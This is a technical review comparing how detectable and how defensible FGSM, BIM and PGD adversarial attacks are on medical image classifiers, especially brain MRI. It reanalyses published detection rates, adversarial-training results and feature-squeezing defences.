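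Fazlija (2025) showed images to 346 people and found that six newer attacks also failed to produce imperceptible changes. Three of these attacks alter colours and three use image-generating models. The AI model GPT-4o consistently detected the altered images for only four of the six, so it is at best a preliminary check.

No published reader study appears to compare FGSM, BIM and PGD on brain MRI. The claim that radiologists are less likely to notice iterative attacks on these scans therefore rests on similarity scores and on evidence from other images.

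### Altered anatomy

Changing the anatomy in an image is a different kind of attack. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, researchers used generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce realistic images, to insert cancerous tissue into normal mammograms or remove it from cancerous ones. Five breast radiologists then judged a set of images, half real and half fake. Each identified between 29% and 71% of the fakes and between 61% and 100% of the real images. Overall, the best reader was right 82% of the time and the worst 53%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

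The radiologists then studied 100 fakes alongside the originals and tried again with new images. Two identified clearly more fakes than before, two did about the same, and the least experienced did worse.

These percentages don't measure how visible FGSM, BIM or PGD perturbations are, because the radiologists were looking for false anatomy, not noise. A faint perturbation may lead the classifier to answer "no tumour", but it leaves the tumour visible to a radiologist. According to the mammogram study, this mismatch could expose the attack, but someone would have to look at the scan to notice it.

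A radiologist's check may also fail if the attack happens before the image is reconstructed. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) describes invisible changes to the input of MRI reconstruction software that cause it to insert false structures into the image. The radiologist would then be looking at the wrong anatomy too.

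## How often detectors catch each attack

No attack is consistently the hardest to detect. On brain MRI, four of the five detectors that Joel and colleagues trained caught FGSM most often and BIM least often. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska used a different kind of detector, which caught BIM and PGD more often than FGSM. The results depend on what the detector examines, how the researchers set up the attacks, and whether they count attacks that failed to change the diagnosis.

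### Training a detector on clean and altered scans

The most direct way to detect attacks is to train a second classifier. Developers train the diagnostic classifier and fix its weights, then make an attacked copy of every scan in the training set. They label the originals "clean" and the copies "altered", and train the detector to tell them apart.

Metzen and colleagues attached their detector to a middle layer of the classifier, so that it received the classifier's own features. Joel and colleagues built five detectors that are separate from the classifier. Two are complete networks, ResNet50 and DenseNet-121, which other developers had already trained on photographs. The other three take features from a DenseNet-121 and pass them to a simpler method:

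- Logistic regression gives each feature a weight and adds up the results.
- A random forest takes a vote among many decision trees.
- A support vector machine (SVM) looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two groups.

Joel and colleagues trained all five on clean images and BIM images. They then tested them on a mixture of the clean test images and an altered copy of each one. These are the shares of the brain MRI mixture that each detector labelled correctly:

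| Detector | FGSM, ε = 0.004 | PGD, ε = 0.004 | BIM, ε = 0.004 | FGSM, ε = 0.008 | PGD, ε = 0.008 | BIM, ε = 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 90.0% | 80.5% | 75.8% | 94.4% | 93.5% | 91.7% |
| Logistic regression | 95.1% | 93.9% | 87.0% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| Random forest | 96.5% | 86.9% | 70.9% | 97.9% | 97.9% | 97.9% |
| SVM | 84.1% | 83.9% | 81.3% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
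| ResNet | 73.3% | 90.0% | 85.8% | 89.1% | 92.2% | 88.4% |

At the smaller budget, every detector except ResNet did best on FGSM and worst on BIM, even though they had all trained on BIM images. ResNet did worst on FGSM by a wide margin. Most of the gaps closed when the budget doubled.

With about 1,320 test lesions and as many altered copies, chance would move each accuracy by only one or two percentage points. The differences of 10 points or more are therefore real for these detectors, although retraining the detectors could change those differences.

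### From accuracy to detection rate

These accuracies understate the differences between attacks, because half of each mixture is the same clean scans. Let D be the detection rate, the share of altered scans that the detector flags, and F the false-positive rate, the share of clean scans that it flags by mistake. With equal numbers of clean and altered scans, the accuracy is

A = ½(D + 1 − F)

The detector and the clean scans stay the same when only the attack changes, so F stays the same too. For two attacks,

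A₁ − A₂ = ½(D₁ − D₂)

A gap in accuracy is therefore half the gap in detection rate. The random forest was 25.6 points less accurate on BIM than on FGSM, so its detection rate was 51.2 points lower on BIM.

The formula also limits what each detection rate can be. For the random forest, an accuracy of 96.5% on FGSM means that D = 93% + F. Since D cannot exceed 100%, F is at most 7%. For BIM, D = 41.8% + F, so the detection rate must be between 41.8% and 48.8%. The same calculation for all five detectors at a budget of 0.004 gives:

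| Detector | FGSM | PGD | BIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 80–100% | 61–81% | 52–72% |
| Logistic regression | 90–100% | 88–98% | 74–84% |
| Random forest | 93–100% | 74–81% | 42–49% |
| SVM | 68–100% | 68–100% | 63–94% |
| ResNet | 47–67% | 80–100% | 72–92% |

The rates in each row rise and fall together. For example, if DenseNet caught 90% of FGSM scans, it caught 71% of PGD scans and about 62% of BIM scans. The ranges overlap for several detectors, but the order of the rates within each row is certain.

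At the larger budget, three detectors each scored exactly the same on all three attacks, most likely because they caught every altered scan and made mistakes only on clean ones. If so, the share of clean scans wrongly flagged (F) was 4.2% for the random forest, 9.4% for logistic regression and 31.8% for the SVM. The SVM's small gaps between attacks would then not show that it is a good detector, given how many clean scans it flagged.

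False positives matter more in a hospital than in a balanced test, because nearly all hospital scans are clean. If one scan in a thousand were altered, a detector that caught 98% of altered scans and flagged 2% of clean ones would produce about 20 false positives for every altered scan it caught.

### Why BIM was harder to catch than PGD

The detectors were at least as accurate on PGD as on BIM in every comparison at a perturbation budget of 0.004, across five detectors and three types of image. The attacks' step settings are a more likely cause than the choice between BIM and PGD.

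In the group's 2021 attack experiment, BIM's steps added up to exactly the perturbation budget, while PGD's added up to more. If the detection study used the same settings, BIM would have produced the smallest actual perturbations and FGSM the largest. Four of the five MRI detectors caught BIM least often, PGD more often and FGSM most often.

This explanation also fits the effect of the budget. A change twice as large is easier to find, and once a detector catches nearly everything, detection rates can't differ much between attacks. But at a fixed budget of 0.004, most of the MRI detectors caught the more harmful iterative attacks less often than FGSM, so more harm did not by itself make an attack easier to catch.

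The order differed on the other images. On CT scans, all five detectors did worst on BIM, but the two complete networks did best on PGD and the three feature-based detectors did best on FGSM. On mammograms, ResNet labelled every image correctly, and the other four did best on PGD. The random forest was 58.8% accurate on FGSM mammograms, so its detection rate was less than 18 points above its false-positive rate.

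A detector can also score low because its training failed. Joel and colleagues found that training on smaller perturbations helps a detector catch small perturbations, until the clean and altered images become too similar for it to learn the difference. Metzen and colleagues saw this with a version of BIM that limits the overall length of the perturbation. A detector trained on the smallest perturbations did no better than guessing, but one trained on perturbations three times as large labelled 78% of the same test images correctly, which shows that the small perturbations were detectable.

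Training on BIM also seems to prepare a detector for FGSM. On small photographs, Metzen and colleagues' detectors transferred better from BIM to FGSM than from FGSM to BIM, but the difference nearly disappeared on larger photographs from ten categories. There, a detector trained on FGSM was 89% accurate on FGSM and 84% on BIM, while one trained on BIM was 88% accurate on FGSM and 87% on BIM. The MRI detectors' good results on FGSM are therefore unsurprising, even though they were trained only on BIM. ResNet's poor result is harder to explain, but it may have learned a pattern specific to iterative attacks.

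### Adding noise and diagnosing again

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska's method needs no separate detection network. It tests whether a diagnosis survives a small random disturbance:

1. The classifier gives the scan a probability of showing a tumour.
2. The program adds random noise to every pixel, with a standard deviation of 0.03, or about 7.7 grey levels.
3. The classifier assesses the noisy scan. The program repeats this with eight different draws of noise and takes the median change in probability.
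4. If the probability moves towards the other diagnosis by more than a set threshold, the program flags the scan.

The standard threshold is

θ = 2 · std(t)

where t is the set of changes that noise causes on clean scans. If those changes follow a normal distribution centred on zero, and only movement towards the other diagnosis counts, about 2.3% of clean scans will exceed the threshold.

The researchers used 7,023 brain images sorted into healthy and tumour, apparently the same Kaggle mixture that Vangala and colleagues audited. They tested two convolutional networks, ResNet50V2 and InceptionV3, and a vision transformer, ViT-B16, which divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. The table gives the detection rate, with the false-positive rate in brackets:

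| Attack | ResNet50V2 | InceptionV3 | ViT-B16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 95.2% (3.0%) | 97.9% (2.6%) | 90.2% (2.2%) |
| BIM | 98.3% (2.0%) | 98.7% (1.9%) | 93.4% (2.3%) |
| PGD | 98.3% (2.8%) | 98.8% (1.7%) | 94.6% (2.5%) |

The noise test caught BIM and PGD more often than FGSM with all three networks, by 0.8 to 4.4 percentage points. The smallest gaps may be due to chance. The false-positive rate for ResNet50V2 varied from 2.0% to 3.0% across attacks, even though it is measured on clean scans, which do not depend on the attack. This is presumably because each run drew different noise. The order was reversed on chest X-rays with ViT-B16, where the test caught 94.6% of FGSM images and about 91% of BIM and PGD images.

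These rates are hard to compare with the previous ones, partly because Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska counted only attacks that changed a correct diagnosis. FGSM failed far more often than BIM and PGD, so they discarded far more FGSM images. Those images would probably have lowered FGSM's detection rate, because they had no wrong diagnosis for noise to reverse.

In their chest X-ray experiments with ResNet50V2, the test caught about 99% of successful attacks. When the researchers included failed attacks and set the threshold by hand, it caught 93.8% of altered images that the network had originally classified correctly. The rate fell to 86.1% when they also included images that the network had originally misclassified.

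The other choice was to stop the attack as soon as the diagnosis flipped. This leaves BIM and PGD scans close to the boundary between the two diagnoses, where the classifier is most sensitive to noise. The network calculates a score z and converts it into a probability,

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A small change in z changes p at a rate of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at the boundary (p = 0.5) but only about 0.01 when the network is 99% sure (p = 0.99). The same small disturbance therefore moves the probability about 25 times as much at the boundary. FGSM takes a single step and cannot stop partway, so it can push a scan well past the boundary. Part of the apparent weakness of BIM and PGD may come from their stopping rule.

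### Why noise might undo iterative attacks more often

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska argue that the noise disrupts the attack and leaves the anatomy intact because it is large compared with the perturbation but small compared with the scan. They are right about the sizes, since their perturbations were at most 0.01. But this doesn't fully explain why the diagnosis reverts, because the noise is added on top of the perturbation and doesn't remove it.

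Suppose the network's score were a linear function of the pixels. For a perturbation δ and noise η, the score would be

z(x + δ + η) = z(x) + Σ gᵢδᵢ + Σ gᵢηᵢ

where gᵢ is now the gradient of the score at pixel i. The last term averages to zero over many draws, and the attack's effect, Σ gᵢδᵢ, stays exactly the same. On a linear network, noise would therefore make the score fluctuate around the wrong diagnosis without returning it to the right one.

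The noise test can work only because a real network's gradients change with the input. Adding noise to the scan therefore changes the gradients, and the perturbation may no longer line up with them. Iterative attacks could be especially vulnerable because they choose each step after the first using the gradient at one specific altered image.

The printing test by Kurakin and colleagues supports this. The table gives their "destruction rate", the share of successful attacks that stopped working after the images were printed and photographed. They tested one set of randomly chosen images and another containing only images that the network had classified correctly before the attack and misclassified with at least 80% confidence after it.

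| Budget (grey levels) | FGSM, random images | BIM, random images | FGSM, confident errors | BIM, confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61.1% | 71.7% | 49.5% | 80.8% |
| 4 | 46.7% | 52.4% | 32.4% | 77.5% |
| 8 | 33.3% | 52.1% | 14.6% | 64.7% |
| 16 | 12.5% | 40.4% | 5.1% | 60.0% |

BIM was more fragile than FGSM at every budget. Each set began with only 102 images, so the smallest gaps are uncertain, but the gaps for confident errors are very large. Kurakin and colleagues also tried simpler changes on 1,000 photographs. Blur, noise and JPEG compression could undo 80% to 90% of iterative attacks, and FGSM was again the most robust. Changes in brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of attacks by either FGSM or BIM.

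The results for confident errors suggest that the stopping rule does not fully explain why BIM images were fragile. If closeness to the boundary were the only cause, the BIM images that the network misclassified confidently should have survived better, but they survived worse. Confidently misclassified FGSM images did survive better. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks reach high confidence through subtle adjustments that depend on exact pixel values.

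This makes fragility a plausible explanation for the brain MRI results, although the networks and images were different and a camera does much more than add noise. Running BIM on MRI scans for a fixed number of steps, well past the point where the diagnosis flips, would test this directly. If the noise test still caught more BIM than FGSM scans, closeness to the boundary could not be the main cause.

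### Detectors that use the classifier's own features

Some detectors look for unusual patterns in the features of the network under attack. The density that Feinman and colleagues used is one example:

K(x) = (1/N) Σ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²)

Here φ(x) is the image's features, and the sum covers the N training images with the same predicted label. The double bars give the distance between two sets of features, and σ controls how quickly a training image's contribution falls with distance. The density, K, is high for an image with many close neighbours and near zero for an image far from all of those training images.

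Feinman and colleagues tracked this density as BIM altered handwritten digits. With each step, the image's features moved away from those of its correct label and towards those of the wrong one. The density for the wrong label usually overtook the density for the correct label near the step at which the prediction changed. Stopping the attack there leaves the image's features between those of the two labels, while continuing moves them closer to those of the wrong label. This may be why the stopping rule made BIM easier to detect on some datasets and harder on others.

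*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* used the density measure and another called local intrinsic dimensionality (LID). LID compares the distances from an image to its n nearest neighbours:

LID(x) = −[(1/n) Σ log(rᵢ / rₙ)]⁻¹

where rᵢ is the distance to the i-th nearest neighbour and rₙ the distance to the farthest of the n. If four neighbours are at distances of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, LID is about 1.7. At 0.9, 0.95, 0.97 and 1, it is about 21. A high value means that the neighbours are all roughly equally far away, which can be a sign that the image does not belong to any familiar group.

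The study also trained detectors directly on the network's features, in one case after rounding them to a few fixed levels. The table gives the AUC for the two detectors with the clearest gaps between attacks:

| Images | Detector | FGSM | BIM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal photographs | LID | 94.20% | 99.63% | 99.52% |
| Retinal photographs | Rounded features | 98.87% | 99.82% | 99.91% |
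| Chest X-rays | LID | 78.40% | 96.92% | 95.20% |
| Chest X-rays | Rounded features | 87.63% | 96.35% | 92.07% |
| Skin photographs | LID | 64.83% | 95.37% | 92.72% |
| Skin photographs | Rounded features | 86.53% | 89.27% | 95.45% |

Density and the unrounded features both detected every attack with AUCs above 98%. Across the four detectors and three types of image, FGSM was the hardest attack to detect in ten of twelve comparisons, and the attacks tied at 100% in the other two.

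FGSM often failed on skin photographs, which may explain some of the gap there. On chest X-rays, FGSM left fewer than 2% of images correctly classified, so failed attacks can't explain much of the gap if the detection test used a similar perturbation budget. The skin results also rest on only 107 original test images.

None of the datasets in this work contains MRI scans, although Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska cite it as a study of MRI classification. Its results therefore cannot show which attack is easiest to detect on brain scans.

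It does suggest a reason for the conflicting MRI results. If a strong attack leaves a clearer trace, that trace would be in the attacked classifier's own features, and the noise test also uses that classifier. Joel and colleagues attacked a VGG16 network but used separate DenseNet and ResNet networks as detectors, and the attacks were not designed to change those networks' features. These detectors may respond more to the size of the actual perturbation, which would make FGSM easier to detect. Their ResNet detector does not fit this pattern, so the explanation needs to be tested by running both kinds of detector on the same MRI scans.

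In the study's transfer test, detectors trained on FGSM or PGD images had an AUC of 100% on the other attacks. This result is less convincing than it looks because the researchers trained and tested the detectors on versions of the same underlying images, so the detectors could have recognised clean images from their training data.

### Reconstruction error in the frequency domain

Najafi and colleagues built a detector that learns only from clean dementia scans. It begins with a Fourier transform, which represents an image as a sum of ripples of different widths and directions. For an image of M by N pixels, the strength and position of each ripple come from

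X(k, l) = Σₘ Σₙ x(m, n) · e^(−2πi(km/M + ln/N))

Here x(m, n) is the brightness of one pixel, and k and l are the numbers of cycles down and across the image. Low values of k and l correspond to broad shapes, such as the outline of the head, and high values correspond to fine detail.

The transform can make a perturbation easier to find, because a smooth scan has little fine detail to hide a faint pattern of pixel-sized changes. It does not make the perturbation larger, since the sum of the squared changes stays the same apart from a fixed factor.

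The transformed scan then passes through an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Najafi and colleagues trained the autoencoder on clean scans, so it should reconstruct clean scans well and unfamiliar patterns poorly. The detector blocks any scan that differs from its reconstruction by more than a set threshold. They also tried two alternatives, which measured distances in the compressed scan and in the autoencoder's output.

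With budgets of 4 and 8 grey levels, reconstruction error gave much better results than either alternative in nearly every test. These are the results at 4 levels:

| Classifier | Unaltered scans | Under attack, no detector | Under attack, reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 97.95% | 41.87% | 97.5–98.0% |
| Inception v3 | 91.33% | 52.14% | 85.6–86.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 94.7% | 51.57% | 90.6–91.2% |
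| VGG16 | 91.08% | 61.75% | 78.9–87.8% |

The ranges come from three ways of training the autoencoder. Najafi and colleagues present the last column as detection results, but the numbers look like diagnostic accuracy on scans that passed the detector. They rise and fall with each classifier's accuracy on unaltered scans. Some results for the weaker alternatives also match, or nearly match, the accuracy with no detector, as expected if the detector blocked almost nothing.

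If this reading is right, the results include neither a detection rate nor a false-positive rate. A detector that blocked every altered scan and half of the clean ones could score as well as a perfect detector. Najafi and colleagues also say they trained the autoencoder on the entire dataset. If that included the clean test scans, the autoencoder would have rebuilt them unusually well, and the detector would appear more accurate than it is.

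The study cannot show how the three attacks rank in any case, because Najafi and colleagues reported one combined result for all seven attacks in their test data. Clean scans made up 37% of that data, and FGSM, BIM, PGD and four attacks that alter particular frequencies each supplied 9%. A detector that missed every FGSM scan could get the same score as one that missed every BIM scan, provided the missed scans fooled the classifier equally often.

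Fourier detectors might catch FGSM more easily than PGD, since Corbino measured sharper changes from pixel to pixel with FGSM in a test on one photograph. Najafi and colleagues could check this on MRI by reporting a separate detection rate for each attack at the same threshold.

### Misdiagnosed and unflagged scans

Neither classification accuracy nor detection rate alone gives the number of dangerous scans. An altered scan does no diagnostic harm if the classifier still gets it right, and a flagged scan can go to a radiologist. A fairer comparison would count the share of all altered scans that are both misdiagnosed and unflagged:

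U = (1/N) Σ wᵢ(1 − dᵢ)

For each of the N scans, wᵢ is 1 if the diagnosis is wrong and 0 otherwise, and dᵢ is 1 if the detector flags the scan and 0 otherwise. Failed attacks stay in the total but add nothing to U, so researchers don't need to discard them.

Joel and colleagues' results are detailed enough to place limits on U for brain MRI. At a budget of 0.004, BIM and PGD each left about 92% of the scans misdiagnosed. At most 8% of the scans could then have been unflagged but correctly diagnosed. With the random forest as the detector, this gives:

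| Attack | Unflagged | Misdiagnosed and unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0–7% | 0–7% |
| PGD | 19–26% | 12–26% |
| BIM | 51–58% | 44–58% |

The ranges do not overlap. With this detector, BIM was far more dangerous than FGSM, whichever scans the detector happened to miss.

The ResNet detector gives a closer result. If it flagged no clean scans, it missed about 53% of FGSM scans and 28% of BIM scans. The group's 2021 network misdiagnosed 57% of scans under FGSM at this budget. If the detection study's network was similar, and the detector missed successful and failed attacks equally often, U would be about 30% for FGSM and 26% for BIM. FGSM's lead would shrink from 25 points in missed scans to 4 points in U, because the network would still have diagnosed many of the missed FGSM scans correctly.

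Joel and colleagues also measured diagnostic accuracy after removing the images that ResNet flagged, counting wrongly removed clean images as failures. On an equal mixture of clean and BIM images, accuracy rose from 50.00% to 74.07% on MRI, from 50.58% to 75.63% on CT and from 50.18% to 76.43% on mammograms. The CT and mammogram results match the classifier's accuracy on clean images alone, so detection removed nearly all the damage. On MRI, accuracy remained well below the original 92.4%, which is consistent with the detector missing about a quarter of the BIM scans.

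U can also be estimated roughly for the noise test. FGSM changed 71% of correct diagnoses, and the test missed 4.8% of the successful attacks on brain MRI with ResNet50V2. Multiplying the two gives a U of about 3.4%. BIM changed at least 93%, but the test missed only 1.7%, for a U of 1.6% to 1.7%. The same calculation gives 1.5% for FGSM and at most 1.3% for BIM with InceptionV3, and 7.0% for FGSM and at most 6.6% for BIM with ViT-B16. These figures are approximate because Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska pooled the success rates across three types of image. They also apply only to scans the classifier originally got right, and the BIM figures apply only to attacks that stopped early.

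For a fair comparison, researchers should set every detector to the same false-positive rate, since a detector that flags everything would reduce U to zero. They should also calculate U on unaltered scans, because some of those are misdiagnosed and unflagged too. Subtracting that figure would leave the harm the attack adds.

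## How well defences hold against each attack

A defended network usually still makes more mistakes under the iterative attack PGD than under FGSM. But defences also undo more of the damage that iterative attacks cause, and on one brain MRI network, adversarial training left almost no difference between FGSM, BIM and PGD. In most of these experiments the attacker does not adapt to the defence, so the defences would probably do worse against an attacker who did.

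### Adversarial training as a minimisation

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that keep the average loss low on clean scans. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep it low on the worst permitted version of each scan:

minimise (1/N) Σ Mᵢ(θ) over θ, where

Mᵢ(θ) = max J(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Mᵢ is the highest loss that any perturbation within the budget can cause on scan i. Finding it is the same problem an attacker tries to solve, so every round of training includes an attack. Mądry and colleagues used PGD to attack the current network, held the altered images fixed, and adjusted the weights to lower the loss on those images. They then ran PGD again on the updated network.

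For smooth functions, Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, justifies holding the attacked images fixed during each weight update, even though the worst perturbation changes whenever the weights do. It shows that the weight change that lowers the loss at the worst image also lowers the worst-case loss. Neural networks do not fully meet the theorem's conditions, and PGD only approximately maximises the loss, but the loss on attacked images fell steadily in the experiments.

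If the true Mᵢ is low enough, no perturbation within the budget can change the diagnosis of that scan. But the developers know only the highest loss their own attack found, and a weak attack can make Mᵢ look small when it isn't.

### Why training on FGSM alone can fail

In the earlier two-pixel example, FGSM moves the scan to (1, 1), where the loss is 0.55 lower than on the clean scan. Training on that image does not directly reduce the loss at (1, −1), where PGD raises it by 2.55.

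A network trained on FGSM images can also learn to infer the correct label from the perturbation, because the attack uses that label to compute it. Kurakin and colleagues called this "label leaking". When they trained and tested a photograph classifier on FGSM images, it got 76.6% of clean images right but 86.2% to 88.7% of the altered ones. With a one-step attack that does not use the correct label, accuracy was, as expected, higher on clean images (77.3%) than on altered ones (72.0% to 73.4%). A defended network that does better on altered scans than on clean ones is therefore suspect.

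Mądry and colleagues found that, at large budgets, FGSM-trained networks had no resistance to PGD and also did poorly on clean images. At small budgets, FGSM often produces an image close to PGD's, and training on it can be good enough. Whether it is good enough depends on the scans. FGSM and PGD did almost equal harm to the mammogram network that Joel and colleagues attacked, but differed by 32 points on their MRI network at a budget of 0.002, so FGSM training looks much riskier for the MRI network.

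### A brain MRI network trained on PGD

Joel and colleagues trained their 2021 lesion classifier against PGD with a budget of 0.004. They then tested it at a budget of 0.002:

| Attack | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, PGD training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 56.36% | 88.64% | 32.28 |
| BIM | 29.02% | 87.42% | 58.40 |
| PGD | 24.32% | 87.20% | 62.88 |

The paper's text gives the gain under PGD as 73.2 points, but the two accuracies differ by 62.88.

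Relative to the original 93.64% accuracy on clean scans, training recovered 87% of the accuracy lost to FGSM and about 91% of that lost to PGD. The final MRI scores span only 1.44 points, or about 19 lesions, so the choice of attack made almost no difference after training. FGSM still did the least harm and PGD the most, and the same order held on CT scans and mammograms.

One explanation is that adversarial training made the loss closer to linear. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021) point out in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* that, for a small perturbation, the worst-case loss is approximately the clean loss plus a slope term and a curvature term. Lowering the worst-case loss therefore reduces both slope and curvature. With less curvature, the gradient changes sign less often, so FGSM, BIM and PGD produce similar images.

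A less flattering explanation is that the altered images came from the undefended network. Joel and colleagues do not say whether they recomputed the attacks after training. The difference can be enormous, as Mądry and colleagues found with a PGD-trained photograph classifier that was 87.3% accurate on clean images:

| Network used to compute the attack | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps |
|---|---|---|
| The defended network itself | 56.1% | 50.0% |
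| A separately trained copy with the same defence | 67.0% | 64.2% |
| An undefended copy | 85.6% | 86.0% |

In the last row, the two attacks do very little harm, and almost the same amount. The MRI scores look more like that row than the first. The scores might also be close because the test budget was only half the training budget, which would make any attack on the defended network easier to resist. The study gives too little detail to tell which explanation is right. If the images did come from the undefended network, 87.20% is a black-box result and is weak evidence of how the defence would hold against an attacker with full access.

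### Larger budgets

Adversarial training aims to resist only perturbations within the budget used in training. On handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues saw accuracy fall sharply when perturbations slightly exceeded that budget. Joel and colleagues also found that protection weakened as the test budget grew, on all three kinds of medical image.

The MRI network was trained at a budget of 0.004, the CT network at 0.003 and the mammogram network at 0.002. The paper gives exact accuracies after training only for a test budget of 0.002, which makes the MRI figures look better than the others. The MRI network was tested at half its training budget, while the mammogram network was tested at its full training budget, where PGD left it 63.39% accurate.

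Joel and colleagues report that when the perturbation budget used in training exceeds a certain size, the network stops learning and does badly on clean and altered images alike. Mądry and colleagues similarly found that small networks trained against PGD gave the same answer to every image, even though they could learn the task from clean images. A network needs more capacity to resist attacks than to classify clean images.

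### Adding a detector to a trained network

In 2023 Joel and colleagues compared detection, adversarial training and both together. Half of each test set was clean and half contained BIM images with a budget of 0.004. These were the accuracies:

| Images | Undefended | Detection | Adversarial training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRI | 50.00% | 74.07% | 87.88% | 79.99% |
| CT | 50.58% | 75.63% | 75.76% | 77.59% |
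| Mammograms | 50.18% | 76.43% | 66.61% | 70.36% |

On MRI, adding a detector to the trained network lowered the score by almost 8 points, because clean scans rejected by mistake count as errors, while rejected altered scans are left out of the calculation.

Suppose a trained network correctly classifies 900 of 1,000 clean scans and 860 of 1,000 altered ones, for a score of 88%. A detector then removes 800 altered scans and, by mistake, 100 clean ones. If the network's accuracy on each type of scan stays the same, it gets 810 of the remaining 900 clean scans and 172 of the remaining 200 altered scans right. The 100 wrongly rejected scans still count as errors, so the score falls to 982 out of 1,200, or 81.8%.

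If an undefended network gets 920 clean scans and 80 altered ones right, the same detector would raise its score from 50% to 70.3%, because the network would have misdiagnosed nearly all the altered scans that the detector removes. The trained network would have diagnosed most of them correctly.

With D as the detection rate and F as the false-positive rate, the score is

S = [c(1 − F) + a(1 − D)] / (2 − D)

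where c and a are the network's accuracies on clean and altered scans. If both equal p, this becomes

S = p · [1 − F / (2 − D)]

Any false positives then lower the score, no matter how many attacks the detector catches. If the trained MRI network was about equally accurate on both halves, its drop to 79.99% would mean the detector wrongly rejected about 11% of clean scans.

That penalty is fair if a rejected scan gets no diagnosis. If the scan goes to a radiologist instead, the rejection creates extra work. Adding a detector can never increase the share of scans that are both misdiagnosed and unflagged.

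The detector made no mistakes on mammograms, so the scores with detection are the networks' accuracies on clean images. Adversarial training had cut clean accuracy from 76.43% to 70.36%. The trained network averaged 66.61% over the whole set, so it must have been about 62.9% accurate on the BIM mammograms. The 2021 network scored 63.57% under BIM at half that budget. Such a small decline at twice the budget is surprising for an attack aimed directly at a defended network. In the 2023 description, all four approaches appear to have faced the same set of altered images, presumably computed on the original classifier. In that case, the 87.88% on MRI is also a black-box result.

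### The cost on clean scans

The drop in performance on clean mammograms also occurs with other medical images. Han and colleagues found that adversarial training significantly lowered performance on clean images in two small collections, one of knee MRI and one of chest CT. The drop was smaller with 191,027 chest X-rays. They suggest that adversarial training flattens the loss function so much that the network does not use faint but useful details.

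Their remedy changes batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network to a standard average and spread. During training, they used separate normalisation settings for clean and altered images but shared the rest of the weights. With the clean settings, the networks performed as well as ordinary ones on all three collections.

It is less clear that a hospital would get accuracy and resistance together. Han and colleagues found that the loss surface changed dramatically when they switched between the two settings, and a hospital doesn't know whether a scan it receives has been perturbed. A good score on clean scans under one setting doesn't show that the model resists attacks under that setting.

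### Feature squeezing

Feature squeezing simplifies an image so that small changes have less effect. Yinusa and Faezipour combined it with training on both FGSM and PGD images, which they call ensemble adversarial training. They reduced the number of brightness levels to 16 (4 bits) and slightly blurred the image over blocks of 3 by 3 pixels.

The 16 levels left after rounding are 17 ordinary grey levels apart. With a budget of 0.01, or 2.55 grey levels, rounding erases the change to most pixels. If brightness values are evenly spread, about 15% of pixels cross a rounding boundary and jump by a full 17 grey levels, so the average change stays the same. The blur then spreads those jumps over neighbouring pixels, where some cancel out. In the black background, a rise of 2.55 grey levels rounds back to zero.

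Accuracy on four-class brain MRI rose from 32% to 54% under FGSM and from 13% to 47% under PGD. The study did not test BIM. Its class results allow the same estimates as before the defence, assuming the same 1,143 scans:

| Error | FGSM, before | FGSM, after | PGD, before | PGD, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour labelled "no tumour" | 10% | 10% | 13% | 19% |
| Tumour given the wrong type | 71% | 42% | 83% | 50% |
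| Healthy scan labelled as a tumour | 37% | 18% | 65% | 11% |

The defence cut false alarms and confusion between tumour types, but it did not reduce missed tumours, and under PGD it seems to have increased them. The network had become readier to answer "no tumour", which raised its overall accuracy while making the most dangerous error more common. Meningiomas fared worst: under FGSM, the network recognised 29% of them before the defence and 16% after it. (The class results for FGSM imply an overall accuracy of about 57%, slightly above the reported 54%.)

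Yinusa and Faezipour write that the defence did not compromise accuracy on clean scans, but they give no figure to compare with the original 96%. That figure matters because coarser brightness levels and blurring remove real detail along with the perturbation. They also kept the squeezing settings constant, so the effect of squeezing can't be separated from that of the training. They used two sets of attack settings, with budgets of 0.05 and 0.01, but don't make clear which produced the final scores. The attacks before the defence used 0.01.

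These results give some support to the claim by Jaswal and colleagues that iterative attacks are harder to defend against. After the defence, accuracy was lower under PGD than under FGSM, by 7 points here and by 1.4 points in the 2021 MRI experiment. But both defences recovered a larger share of the accuracy lost to PGD (41% here, compared with 34% for FGSM), so by that measure PGD was easier to defend against. For BIM, the only evidence on brain MRI is the 2021 experiment, and it is uncertain where its altered images came from.

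### Attackers who expect the defence

An adaptive attacker knows which defence is in use and plans for it. Many published detectors have failed completely against such attackers.

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that, with unlimited computing time, the best detector can withstand perturbations at most twice as large as the best classifier can. The detector's advantage is that it only has to reject a suspicious scan, without working out the right diagnosis.

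The proof starts with a diagnostic system that can also reject scans. Call it robust on a scan if it diagnoses the clean version correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the right diagnosis or rejects it. From this system one can build a classifier that never rejects anything and withstands changes of up to ε/2:

1. Run the system on the incoming scan. If it gives a diagnosis, use that.
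2. If it rejects the scan, search all images within ε/2 of the scan for one that it accepts, and use the diagnosis of that image.

If the original system is robust to changes of up to 8 grey levels, an attacker might change a scan by up to 4 levels and have it rejected. A search for an accepted image within 4 levels of the altered scan must then succeed, because the clean scan is within that distance and the system accepts it. Any other image the search finds is at most 4 + 4 = 8 levels from the clean scan, which is within the range where the system is robust, so its diagnosis of that image is right.

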